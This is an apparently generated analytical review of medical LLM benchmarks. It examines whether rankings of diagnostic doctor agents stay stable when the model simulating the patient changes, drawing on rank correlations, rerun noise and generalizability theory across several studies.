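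A test for an interaction bootstraps the change in A's lead when the patient changes. In the earlier example, A's lead goes from +10 with patient X to −4 with patient Z, a change of 14 points. By Wang's rule, each lead has a standard error of about 7 points on 50 cases at success rates near 50%, so the change has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Even a reversal of that size would be within the range expected by chance in a test of 50 cases.

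### Why a swap needs a rerun of the same patient

When researchers change the model that simulates the patient, they have to run every encounter again, because the doctor agent asks different questions once the patient's replies change. The doctor agent and the patient also produce somewhat different text each time, even when neither model has changed. A difference in results between two simulated patients therefore combines the effect of changing the simulator with random variation between runs. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own patient swaps.

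The remedy is to run patient X twice. Because nothing changes between the two X runs, any difference between them must be noise, and it provides a baseline for the difference between X and Z. Suppose there are five doctor agents, which form ten pairs. If two of the ten pairs switch order between the X runs, tau is 0.6. If tau between X and Z is also 0.6, changing the simulator model altered the ranking no more than a rerun did. But if repeated X runs give identical rankings and Z reverses the same two pairs every time, the simulator model is almost certainly the cause. A single rerun gives only a rough baseline because its tau also varies by chance, so several reruns of both patients are better.

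Other studies also use this kind of control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For twelve of the systems in one question set, Anand generated two more sets of answers under identical settings, so the true difference was zero. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applies the idea to rankings. It compares two rankings from equally large samples of one benchmark to measure how much sampling alone makes them differ.

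Chen and colleagues measured rerun noise separately from the effect of a deliberate change. They gave three models 150 tool-calling tasks and ran them ten times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. At most 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure across these runs. The researchers then reworded the prompts in four harmless ways. Average scores barely changed, but the models passed and failed different tasks, and this variation was typically 11 to 58 times as large as the rerun noise. Because reruns varied so little, the effect of the wording was clear. Diagnostic conversations are probably much noisier, because a small change in an early reply can alter the rest of the interview.

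The models also have to generate new replies in the rerun. When Anand first repeated the judgments, the service that passed requests to the models returned stored copies of earlier replies 99.8% of the time. This made the judges look perfectly consistent, and Anand noticed only because the replies had the same identification numbers as the earlier ones. Fewer than one in four of the 628 papers Anand audited stated whether the evaluation had run more than once.

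### Voorhees's test with search engines

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced a similar problem decades earlier. Its standard tests use documents, search topics and a person's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. People disagree about relevance, so critics argued that the scores depended on who made the judgments. Ellen Voorhees of NIST answers in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the aim is to compare systems, so disagreements matter only if they change the comparison.

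Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether system rankings hold when different assessors judge relevance. The study used data from TREC, a series of workshops where research teams run their systems on the same topics. Three assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 topics, and NIST used 14 assessors in all. Voorhees combined their judgments in different ways, for example taking one assessor's judgments on the first topic and another's on the second. Each combination produced a new score for every system and a new ranking.

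The scores changed considerably, but the rankings hardly did. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on the experiment, gives a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings, which means that about 3% of the pairs switched order. This happened even though any two assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. Their disagreements probably affected most systems similarly and averaged out over the 48 topics. The result also held with other topics, performance measures and groups of assessors.

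*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a newer collection with 43 search queries. Eight researchers made new judgments, and the new rankings had a tau of 0.897 and a rho of 0.977 with the original. The paper cites a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's study, which is lower than on NIST's slide but still high.

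Voorhees's assessors judged documents that the systems had already returned, so replacing an assessor could change a system's score but not its behaviour. That is closer to replacing the judge in a medical benchmark than to replacing the simulated patient. The patient's answers affect which questions the doctor agent asks next, so changing the simulator can alter the result in more ways. Voorhees's experiment is therefore a good model for testing whether a ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that a ranking of diagnostic agents will stay the same when the simulator changes.

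### Disorder among the leaders

Some systems in Parry and colleagues' study changed rank a lot despite the high correlations. Many of the older systems, which match keywords, kept their places. Systems that ran on LLMs or had learned from them moved much more, and some that used GPT-4o fell significantly under the new judgments. These included some of the strongest systems, which matter most to someone choosing a search system.

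For example, suppose a benchmark ranks ten doctor agents. Seven have scores spread between 5% and 60%, and the top three score about 80%, within two points of each other. A new simulator model reverses the order of the top three and leaves the other seven in place. The former winner is now third, but only 3 of the 45 pairs have switched order, so tau is 0.87 and rho is 0.95. Among the top three alone, both correlations are −1. Even if the order of the top three were random, rho for all ten agents would average about 0.98.

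Adding a few weak or outdated agents to a benchmark therefore raises the correlation without making the choice of the best agent any more reliable. Calculating agreement among the leading agents separately, or reporting how often the winner changes, is more useful. These figures will look worse, partly because good agents are hard to tell apart. When the comparison in Anand's data included only ten leading models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets.

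A low correlation can also mislead. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, includes an analysis of how rankings converge as a benchmark grows. On average, a ranking from a limited benchmark is closer to the true ranking than to one from a second benchmark of the same size, because the second ranking has errors of its own. Similarly, a modest tau between the rankings from two simulated patients may make each ranking look less accurate than it is. This applies only to errors that differ between the patients. If both patients have the same fault, the agreement between the rankings overstates their accuracy.

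### What clinical examinations add

A correlation measures how much two rankings differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. Medical educators have long used generalizability theory to do that. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012), a guide for medical teachers, describes it as an extension of classical reliability theory that separates the sources of error in a measurement. Each source, such as the case or the examiner, is called a facet. The analysis estimates how much each facet, and each interaction between facets, contributes to the variance of the scores (the square of their typical spread). The equation for doctor agents above has the same form, with the agent in place of the student.

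One analysis comes from a French medical school, where 73 students took an examination with three stations, each a separate encounter. *Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality of high-stakes objective structured clinical examinations* breaks down the students' clinical skills scores as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Student | 8% |
| Station | 24% |
| Student-by-station interaction | 28% |
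| Residual error | 40% |

Overall differences between students made up the smallest share of the variation in scores. The interaction between student and station was more than three times as large, meaning that different students did well at different stations, so a ranking from one station would have been a poor guide to a ranking from another.

A station combines a case with the person who plays the patient, so a breakdown like this can't show whether a student struggled with the disease or the actor. Separating the two requires several actors to play the same case, which is expensive. This is much easier with simulated patients, because every simulator model can play every case for every doctor agent.

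The breakdown also shows where extra testing effort would help. In Brennan's worked example in *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, the interaction between people and tasks had a variance of 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for people themselves, while the interaction between people and raters was zero. People's relative scores therefore depended much more on the task than on the rater. Five tasks with three raters each gave a reliability coefficient of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means no error. Ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82, with a third fewer ratings.

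The coefficient in that example is for rankings: the variance of the people or agents under test, divided by that variance plus the variance of all errors that can change their order. Another coefficient, for absolute scores, also counts errors that raise or lower everyone's scores together, so it is the right one for a safety threshold. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the difference with artificial data on LLMs that grade language learners' writing. For a single grading model with a single prompt, the coefficient was 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for their absolute scores. Repeated runs of the same set-up agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but reruns can't show how the results would differ with another model or prompt.

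Adding cases to a test of doctor agents reduces the noise and most of the case effects, but not the agent-by-simulator interaction. As an invented example, suppose the variance between agents is 100, the variance of the interaction is 25, and the variance of all other errors is 42 with 50 cases, which matches the earlier standard error of 6.5 points. The ranking coefficient is then 100 / (100 + 25 + 42), or 0.60. With 500 cases, the variance of the other errors falls to 4.2 and the coefficient rises to 0.77, but no number of cases can raise it above 0.80. Averaging each agent's score over two simulator models halves the variance of the interaction and raises that limit to 0.89.

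Anand found such a limit in real data on LLM judges. On questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, the coefficient for a single judge could not exceed 0.60. The limit was 0.80 if the pool of possible judges included only six current models. On the other three question sets, the limit with current judges was between 0.83 and 0.93. The same algebra applies to simulated patients, but these figures can't be transferred to them because their interactions with doctor agents may be larger or smaller.

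Whether the interaction between agent and simulator counts as error depends on what a benchmark's designers claim. If they claim only that agent A beats agent B when GPT-4 plays the patient, the interaction is part of what they set out to measure, and they don't need to test another simulator model. If they claim that A is better at questioning patients, they have to treat GPT-4 as one of many models that could have played the patient, and the interaction is error.

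## What happened when researchers swapped the patient for one or a few doctor agents?

Several research groups have rerun a test of doctor agents with a different simulator model, usually as a short check in an appendix. In most of these checks, a doctor agent's accuracy changed by only a few percentage points. But most included only one or two doctor agents, so they provide little evidence about rankings. A study of hospital referrals tested eight doctor models with two simulator models, and the doctors' ranking changed with the simulator.

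### The first swaps in AgentClinic

In 2024, Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor agent in AgentClinic and changed the LLM that played the patient. The doctor agent diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral-8x7B. With GPT-3.5 as the doctor agent, accuracy was 38% with a GPT-4 patient and 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient. These models are long out of date, but the 2026 journal version repeats the figures and the explanations for them.

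The differences are small compared with the noise. The 95% interval for the GPT-4 doctor with the GPT-4 patient runs from 44% to 58%, which includes both lower scores. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two patients would then be about 3.4 points on 215 cases. The 4-point drop with GPT-3.5 amounts to about nine cases and could easily be chance. The 6-point drop with Mixtral is borderline.

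The one-point difference between the GPT-3.5 doctor's scores with the two patients is even weaker evidence. Its score with the GPT-4 patient was 38% in this test but 36.6% in the main comparison, and that 1.4-point difference is larger than the difference between the two patients.

Schmidgall and colleagues read the conversations and noticed that the GPT-3.5 patient more often repeated the doctor's question back, while the GPT-4 patient added more about its symptoms. In their two examples, the GPT-3.5 patient denies having had muscle twitching or cramps, and the GPT-4 patient, asked about recent infections, mentions two colds and a stomach bug. But these are answers to different questions, and a "yes" naturally comes with more detail than a "no".

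The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not count the echoes or the extra facts. They had earlier counted how many relevant facts the doctor agent uncovers. Repeating that count with each patient would have shown whether the GPT-3.5 patient revealed less.

### Does a doctor agent do better with its own model as the patient?

The GPT-3.5 doctor gained almost nothing from the GPT-4 patient, which should have helped any doctor agent if it was more informative. Schmidgall and colleagues suspected that talking to a different model hurt the doctor's performance enough to cancel the benefit. They cited research on self-preference in LLM judges and suggested that doctor agents may similarly benefit from talking to a patient that runs on their own model.

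The two same-model pairings total 89 points (52 + 37) and the two mixed pairings total 86 (48 + 38). The 3-point difference favours the same-model hypothesis, but its standard error is nearly 5 points even if matching the scores by case reduces it. The data therefore don't require a special explanation for the GPT-3.5 doctor.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide a second set of figures in *Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent*. They ran AgentClinic with GPT-4 and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. They used 120 licensing-exam cases and 120 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), without the images.

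| Model in each role | Exam cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in all four roles | 59.2% | 25.0% |
| o1 as the patient only | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| o1 as the doctor only | 77.5% | 38.3% |
| o1 in all four roles | 75.8% | 35.8% |

When o1 replaced GPT-4 as the patient, the GPT-4 doctor correctly diagnosed one fewer exam case and two fewer NEJM cases, and the running time per case more than doubled. Xu and colleagues conclude that o1 tends to do worse at simple tasks such as supplying a patient's information, but a difference of one or two cases out of 120 is too small to support that. Their other suggestion, that the patient's role is too passive for a stronger model to make much difference, fits the results better.

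The sum of same-model pairings minus mixed pairings is −0.8 points on both case sets, so there is no sign that matching the models helps. However, the last row of the table also changes the models that report test results and judge the diagnosis, and a stricter judge, for instance, could have hidden a small benefit. Still, the two studies together give very little reason to believe that doctor agents do better when the patient runs on their own model.

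### A steady score for one agent

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into consultations. They chose the simulator model with a record-grounding test, which checks whether the patient's answers follow from its case record. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat each played the patient in 100 short dialogues, with about six questions per dialogue. An answer counted as a hit if it followed the relevant rule:

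- If the record contains the answer, the patient's reply must agree with it.
- If the record doesn't contain the answer, the patient must admit that it doesn't know.
- If the doctor asks about a symptom that is absent from the record, the patient must deny having it.

The researchers repeated the test with three doctor models, and DeepSeek-Chat came first or close to first each time. That consistency is a better reason for choosing a patient model than convenience or price. But the rules do not penalise oversharing, so a patient that answers correctly and then recites the rest of its record still scores a hit. The third rule also turns a gap in the record into a firm denial, a problem SAPS also has.

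Mohamed and colleagues then checked whether the choice of patient model affected diagnosis. They kept GPT-4o as the doctor agent and ran 100 cases with each of the three patient models. A quarter of the cases were easy, half medium and a quarter hard. Accuracy was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. They interpret this as low sensitivity to the patient model.

That's a fair reading for GPT-4o, but a true difference of several points could have gone unnoticed, because with 100 cases the standard error of each difference is probably between 4 and 5 points. A large effect, such as a drop from 30% to 15%, is very unlikely.

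The check can't show whether changing the simulator changes how agents rank, because a ranking needs at least two agents. When one agent is tested with a different simulated patient, the change in its score is the sum of the simulator's general effect and that agent's interaction with the simulator. Separating the two requires running another agent. Suppose a second agent scored 27% with DeepSeek-Chat and 34% with Claude. GPT-4o would rank above it with DeepSeek-Chat and below it with Claude, although GPT-4o's own score barely changed.

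In its main results, *MedRoundsQA* ranks fifteen doctor models with DeepSeek-Chat as the only patient. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 42%, and eight of the fourteen gaps between neighbouring models are under 2 points. GPT-4o is in fourth place, 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5. If a different patient model changed some doctors' scores slightly more than others', many of these places could change, though probably not first place, where Kimi-K2.5 leads by 5.5 points.

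The patient's design made a bigger difference than its model. When Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same but changed the patient's level of education, accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels. All the models they tested did better with more educated patients, so the effect is probably largely a shared shift in scores.

### A trained agent with unfamiliar patients

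Changing the simulated patient at test time can show whether a trained agent depends on the one it practised with, a question that *ResidencyRL* only partly answered. In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask more useful questions. They rewarded each question according to how much new and important information it drew from the patient, which was played by Qwen2.5-72B.

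They then tested the finished agent with other patients on multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from CMB, a collection of Chinese medical exams that the agent had not trained on. Two further versions changed the simulator's design. One added a fact-checker to reduce invented answers, and the other gave the patients different personality types.

| Patient in the test | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
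| Qwen2.5-72B (the default) | 55.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.2% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5 | 57.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with fact-checker | 59.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with personality types | 58.2% | 44.3% |

On MedQA, the agent did slightly worse with the familiar patient than with any other, so it doesn't seem to have relied on that patient's quirks. The fact-checker raised accuracy by 2.8 points over plain Qwen3-32B, more than any change of model did. The design seems to matter more than the model, as in *MedRoundsQA*.

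The CMB scores are a weak test of whether changing the patient matters, because the agent receives half of the facts before it asks anything and can choose from the listed answers. The original Llama model scored 44.1% on CMB without asking any questions, 1.4 points below the trained agent with its default patient. If the patient's replies add so little to the score, changing the patient can hardly alter it. The patient has more influence on MedQA, where the agent starts with only the main complaint. There, the original model scored 48.3% without asking questions, and the trained agent scored 55.6% with its default patient.

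Ding and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a specific simulator during training. But they changed the simulated patient only in the test, so their result applies only to the finished agent. To support their conclusion about training, they would have to train another agent with a different simulated patient.

The researchers also didn't test any rival agents with the new patients. With the default patient, the trained agent's closest rival on MedQA was the same Llama model trained with a simpler reward, which scored exactly 1 point lower. Changing the patient model moved the trained agent's score by up to 1.6 points. The lead may well hold with the new patients, because the rival's score would probably rise too, but this check can't confirm it.

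### Eight doctor models and two patients

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, choosing the right hospital department for a patient. In many Chinese hospitals, patients go directly to a specialist department, and a nurse at a guidance desk helps them choose it. The doctor agent takes the nurse's place. It receives the patient's opening complaint, asks up to five follow-up questions and names a department after each reply. The test uses 860 patient records and the department lists of two hospitals, one with 45 and one with 25.

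GPT-4o played the patient in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-Chat did so in a second run. Eight doctor models took part in both runs. These are their scores after the fifth question:

| Doctor model | 45 departments, GPT-4o patient | 45 departments, DeepSeek patient | 25 departments, GPT-4o patient | 25 departments, DeepSeek patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
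| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 63.9% | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.1% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 47.6% | 45.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.4% | 50.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 41.0% | 59.3% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.5% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 32.1% |

In the published results for the DeepSeek patient, every model except GPT-3.5 does better at the hospital with more departments, which is the harder task. With the GPT-4o patient, all eight models do worse there. The two hospital labels were almost certainly reversed for the seven models in the DeepSeek results, so this table switches them back.

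GPT-4o ranks first and Mixtral last in all four columns, but the order of the models between them is less stable than Liu and colleagues' description of the ranking as "broadly consistent" suggests. With 45 departments, 6 of the 28 model pairs switch order (tau = 0.57, rho = 0.76), compared with 3 pairs with 25 departments (tau = 0.79, rho = 0.90). Using the labels as published would give 5 and 6 switched pairs, respectively, so correcting the labels did not create the disagreement.

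Gemma and Llama account for most of it. With 45 departments, Llama leads Gemma by 6.6 points when GPT-4o plays the patient and trails by 13.8 when DeepSeek does, a change of about 20 points. With 860 records, the standard error of that change should be only 2 to 3 points, so the choice of cases can't explain it.

Gemma's result looks like a large agent-by-simulator interaction, but it could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues did not report a rerun with the same patient, and they ran the experiments over a long period, during which the models behind the services may have changed. The published figures also probably contain at least one typing error, since Claude's accuracy goes from 61% to 81% to 62% over three consecutive turns. Gemma's result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

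The swap may also change what the test measures. With 45 departments and the GPT-4o patient, the GPT-4o doctor improved from 62.4% after the opening complaint to 67.9% after five questions. With the DeepSeek patient, it improved only from 68.8% to 69.5%. Perhaps the DeepSeek patient reveals more in its first reply and leaves less to ask about. If so, good questions would raise GPT-4o's score less in a test with this patient. The Gemini doctor, however, gained slightly more from questioning the DeepSeek patient than from questioning the GPT-4o patient.

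GPT-4o may also have had an advantage when it played both doctor and patient. With GPT-4o as the patient, it led the runner-up by 9.8 points with 45 departments and 8.6 with 25. With DeepSeek as the patient, its lead was 5.1 and 4.5 points. But Llama and Mixtral, which are unrelated to GPT-4o, also gained little from the switch to DeepSeek, so the lead could have shrunk without any same-model advantage.

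### Physicians in the patient's role

Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their main patient after comparing it with people. Three physicians played the patients in 30 of the cases, and LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, played the same patients. GPT-4o was the doctor agent in every conversation. Of the LLM patients, GPT-4o was closest to the physicians on all four measures: the length, confidence and coherence of the patient's replies, and the number of turns the doctor agent needed before it made a referral.

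None of these measures is referral accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether the doctor agent would have scored the same with physicians as with GPT-4o. A simulated patient could match the physicians' average reply length and still leave out the one symptom that points to the right department. The comparison also used only one doctor agent, so it can't test whether a ranking of agents would hold.

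Physicians are also an unusual reference for how patients talk. They know which details matter and can describe symptoms in an orderly way, so a model that resembles them may be easier to question than most real patients. Separately, a physician reviewed simulated conversations turn by turn. The simulated patient kept to the facts of its case but sometimes used slightly clinical wording. In one example, it did not mention that its symptoms had become more frequent in the past three days.

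### Simulators from other projects

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) changed much more than the model in *MOBAYES*. In their system, an LLM only phrases the questions and turns the patient's replies into structured facts. A separate statistical module calculates the probability of each disease, picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most, and decides when to stop.

Researchers tested MoBayes with three patient simulators from other projects, each on 100 cases. Two of these, PatientSim and the history-taking simulator from a system called MEDDxAgent, played patients from DDxPlus, a large set of synthetic records. The third was AgentClinic's patient simulator, which used AgentClinic's own cases. MoBayes outperformed the earlier diagnostic systems in all three settings, which is encouraging because the simulators' prompts and dialogue rules differ so much.

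The ranking of the weaker systems changed with the patient simulator. Three of these systems used the same LLM, GPT-5.4-nano, with different prompts. With PatientSim, the system with an ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt ranked the right disease first in 52% of cases, compared with 42% and 40% for the other two. With the MEDDxAgent simulator, the step-by-step prompt scored 41%, and the prompt that had scored 40% was the best of the three at 45%.

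This isn't evidence of an effect of the simulator model, because the two DDxPlus tests used different patients from the dataset and the simulators differ in design. With 100 cases per test, chance alone could also reorder scores this close together. To separate these causes, Kesmen and colleagues would have to run all the simulators on the same cases with the same underlying LLM, and then change that LLM.

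The system's design suggests how an answer with no basis in the patient's record could affect the diagnosis. The statistical module gives less weight to a hedged reply, such as "I think I had a fever", but counts a confident reply in full, even if the simulated patient made it up. A simulator model that hedges when the record has no answer should therefore distort the diagnosis less than one that invents confident answers.

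### The checks side by side

The table leaves out KlinikeBench, whose swap test is much larger.

| Study | Patients compared | Doctor agents compared | Cases | Result | Could it test a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral | GPT-4 with all three; GPT-3.5 with two | 215 | 52%, 48%, 46%; 38%, 37% | Barely: one pair of agents, far apart |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, o1 | GPT-4; o1 only with other roles changed too | 120 exam, 120 NEJM | GPT-4 doctor lost one and two cases | No |
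| Mohamed and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o, Claude | GPT-4o | 100 | 30%, 31%, 29% | No: one agent |
| Ding and colleagues | Four models, plus two changes of design | One trained agent | MedQA and CMB questions | 55.6–59.1% on MedQA, 44.1–45.5% on CMB | No: one agent |
| Liu and colleagues, model swap | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat | Eight models | 860 | Same first and last; tau 0.57 and 0.79 | Yes, but without a rerun of the same patient |
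| Liu and colleagues, physicians | Three physicians and several LLMs | GPT-4o | 30 | GPT-4o behaved most like the physicians; no accuracy comparison | No: one agent |
| Kesmen and colleagues | Simulators from three projects | MoBayes and earlier systems | 100 per simulator | MoBayes led throughout; some weaker systems changed places | Not for the model alone: design and cases changed too |

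## What did the largest medical swap test show?

*KlinikeBench* (Fang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight doctor agents with eleven simulator models, for a total of 88 pairings, apparently more than in any other medical swap test. Two other tests had more doctor agents but only three simulator models each. *ClinDEF* compared 15 agents, and *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 on thousands of cases.

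In KlinikeBench, the stronger agents outscored the weaker ones with almost every patient simulator, but the top-ranked agent often changed from one simulator to the next. Chance could explain most of these changes, because each pairing of agent and simulator had only one run on about 50 tasks.

### What counts as a pass

Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote the benchmark's 333 tasks. Each task has a persona for the simulated patient, a set of clinical tools such as laboratory orders and referrals, and a scoring key that the doctor agent can't see. The agent has 32 turns for questions and tool calls together. For a strict pass, it must meet four conditions in the same encounter:

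- **Diagnosis:** the final diagnosis matches the key or an alternative that the clinicians accept.
- **Tools:** the agent uses every required tool. The median task requires five.
- **Details of orders:** its tool calls satisfy any rules the task sets for their contents.
- **History:** it asks about every topic on a must-ask list. The median list has four topics.

A model fails a task if it misses any one requirement, so pass rates are far below diagnostic accuracy. Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models on the full benchmark, made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but passed only 29.4%. It used all the required tools in 44.1%.

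A must-ask topic counts only if the agent raises it, so the agent gets no credit when the patient volunteers the information. An oversharing patient could even lower the pass rate if the agent hears the answer early and never asks the question. Fang and colleagues published only strict pass rates for the swaps, so their results don't show whether diagnostic accuracy changed with the patient.

Clinicians found the simulated patient fairly convincing. Thirty of them rated 35 conversations between a clinician and the simulated patient, along with 15 reference conversations adapted from real patient records, without being told which were which. On a five-point scale, the simulated patient scored 3.76 for human-likeness and the references 3.45. It also scored higher for revealing its history gradually (3.69 against 3.43) and for emotional appropriateness (3.50 against 3.31). With only 15 reference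 conversations, a few stilted ones could explain these differences. The ratings also don't compare the eleven simulator models with one another.

### Eight agents and eleven patients

The default patient is GPT-5.4-mini. For the swap test, Fang and colleagues took 50 of the tasks and replaced the simulator model, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge throughout. Their main text names four simulator models, but a table in the appendix lists eleven. These are the strict pass rates, in percent:

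| Patient | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mean | Rho with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (default) | 24 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 19.3 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 8.5 | 22.8 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 16 | 34 | 32 | 14 | 10 | 24.8 | 0.59 |
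| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 25.8 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 28 | 26 | 18 | 34 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 24.5 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 32 | 26 | 16 | 16.3 | 25.9 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 16 | 28 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25.0 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 34 | 32 | 10 | 36.2 | 26 | 18 | 16 | 25.0 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 27.7 | 30 | 34 | 14 | 34.8 | 16 | 14 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 0.70 |
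| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 18 | 10 | 23.5 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 32 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 23.3 | 0.69 |

The last two columns and the correlations, averages and noise estimates that follow are new calculations from the published scores. Fang and colleagues' appendix refers to rank-agreement statistics in the main text, but the main text contains none.

Seven of the scores are impossible with 50 tasks because they aren't multiples of 2%. All seven fit totals of 46 to 49 tasks (8.5% is 4 out of 47, for example), so a few encounters are probably missing.

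### How far the rankings agree

Several agents tie, so the short formula for rho is slightly inaccurate. The exact method gives tied agents the average of the places they share, then takes the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks. The table shows this calculation for the default patient and GPT-5.4, the pair that agrees least. The average rank among eight agents is 4.5, and the last column multiplies the differences between each agent's two ranks and that average.

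| Doctor agent | Rank with default | Rank with GPT-5.4 | Product of distances from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 5.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | −2.25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

The products add up to 15. The squared distances add up to 41 for the default patient and 41.5 for GPT-5.4, so rho is 15 / √(41 × 41.5), or 0.36.

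Across the ten replacements, rho ranges from 0.36 to 0.88, with a median of 0.72. It averages 0.80 for the three replacements named in the main text (Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5) and 0.65 for the other seven. Fang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is "broadly" preserved, which seems to describe the three named replacements better than the other seven.

First place is especially unstable. GPT-6 Astra leads with the default patient, but with the ten replacements it reaches first place only once, in a three-way tie. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each lead alone with at least one patient. Individual scores also vary a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 24% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 plays the patient and 6% when Sonnet 5 does.

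Still, "broadly" is right about the difference between the strongest and weakest agents. Averaged over the eleven patients, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 score 30.6%, and GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 score 29.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 24%, and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash score 13% to 17%. Comparing each of the top four agents with each of the bottom three on every patient gives 132 comparisons, of which the top-four agent wins 131 and ties one. Choosing the groups after seeing the scores inflates this count somewhat, but a gap of at least 13 points between the groups is hard to dismiss.

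So the test separates strong agents from weak ones regardless of which model simulates the patient. It doesn't show which of the top four is best, and it probably wouldn't have even if the same model had simulated the patient throughout.

### How much of the disorder is luck?

Fang and colleagues didn't rerun the default patient as a baseline for the patient swap. In *MedDDC-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese-language consultations, the typical standard deviation of a model's total score was 1.41 points over five repeated runs. That figure can't be used to estimate the variation in KlinikeBench, because a pass rate on 50 all-or-nothing tasks is likely to vary more than a total that combines several measures.

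KlinikeBench contains two indirect clues about its own noise. One comes from an experiment in which five of the agents reran the 50 tasks under different step limits. Fang and colleagues give a 95% interval for each change in pass rate, and these intervals are 22 to 30 points wide. That implies a standard error of about 6.5 points for the difference between two runs, or about 4.6 for a single run. The true noise may be a little lower, since changing the limit could have had real effects on some tasks.

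The other clue is that the same experiment has a default run of its own, which looks like a repeat of the default run in the patient swap:

| Doctor agent | Default run, step-limit experiment | Default run, patient swap |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 34% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20% | 8% |

Both runs use GPT-5.4-mini as patient and judge, and according to the appendix, all such experiments used the same fixed sample of 50 tasks. The settings probably match, but Fang and colleagues don't give the dates of the runs or the step limit for the patient swap. They describe the default limit as 32 steps in one place and as dependent on the task in another.

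If they do match, Opus 5 gained 10 points and Sonnet 5 gained 12 with the same simulated patient, and Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra in first place. The five differences imply noise of about 5 points per run, close to the first estimate.

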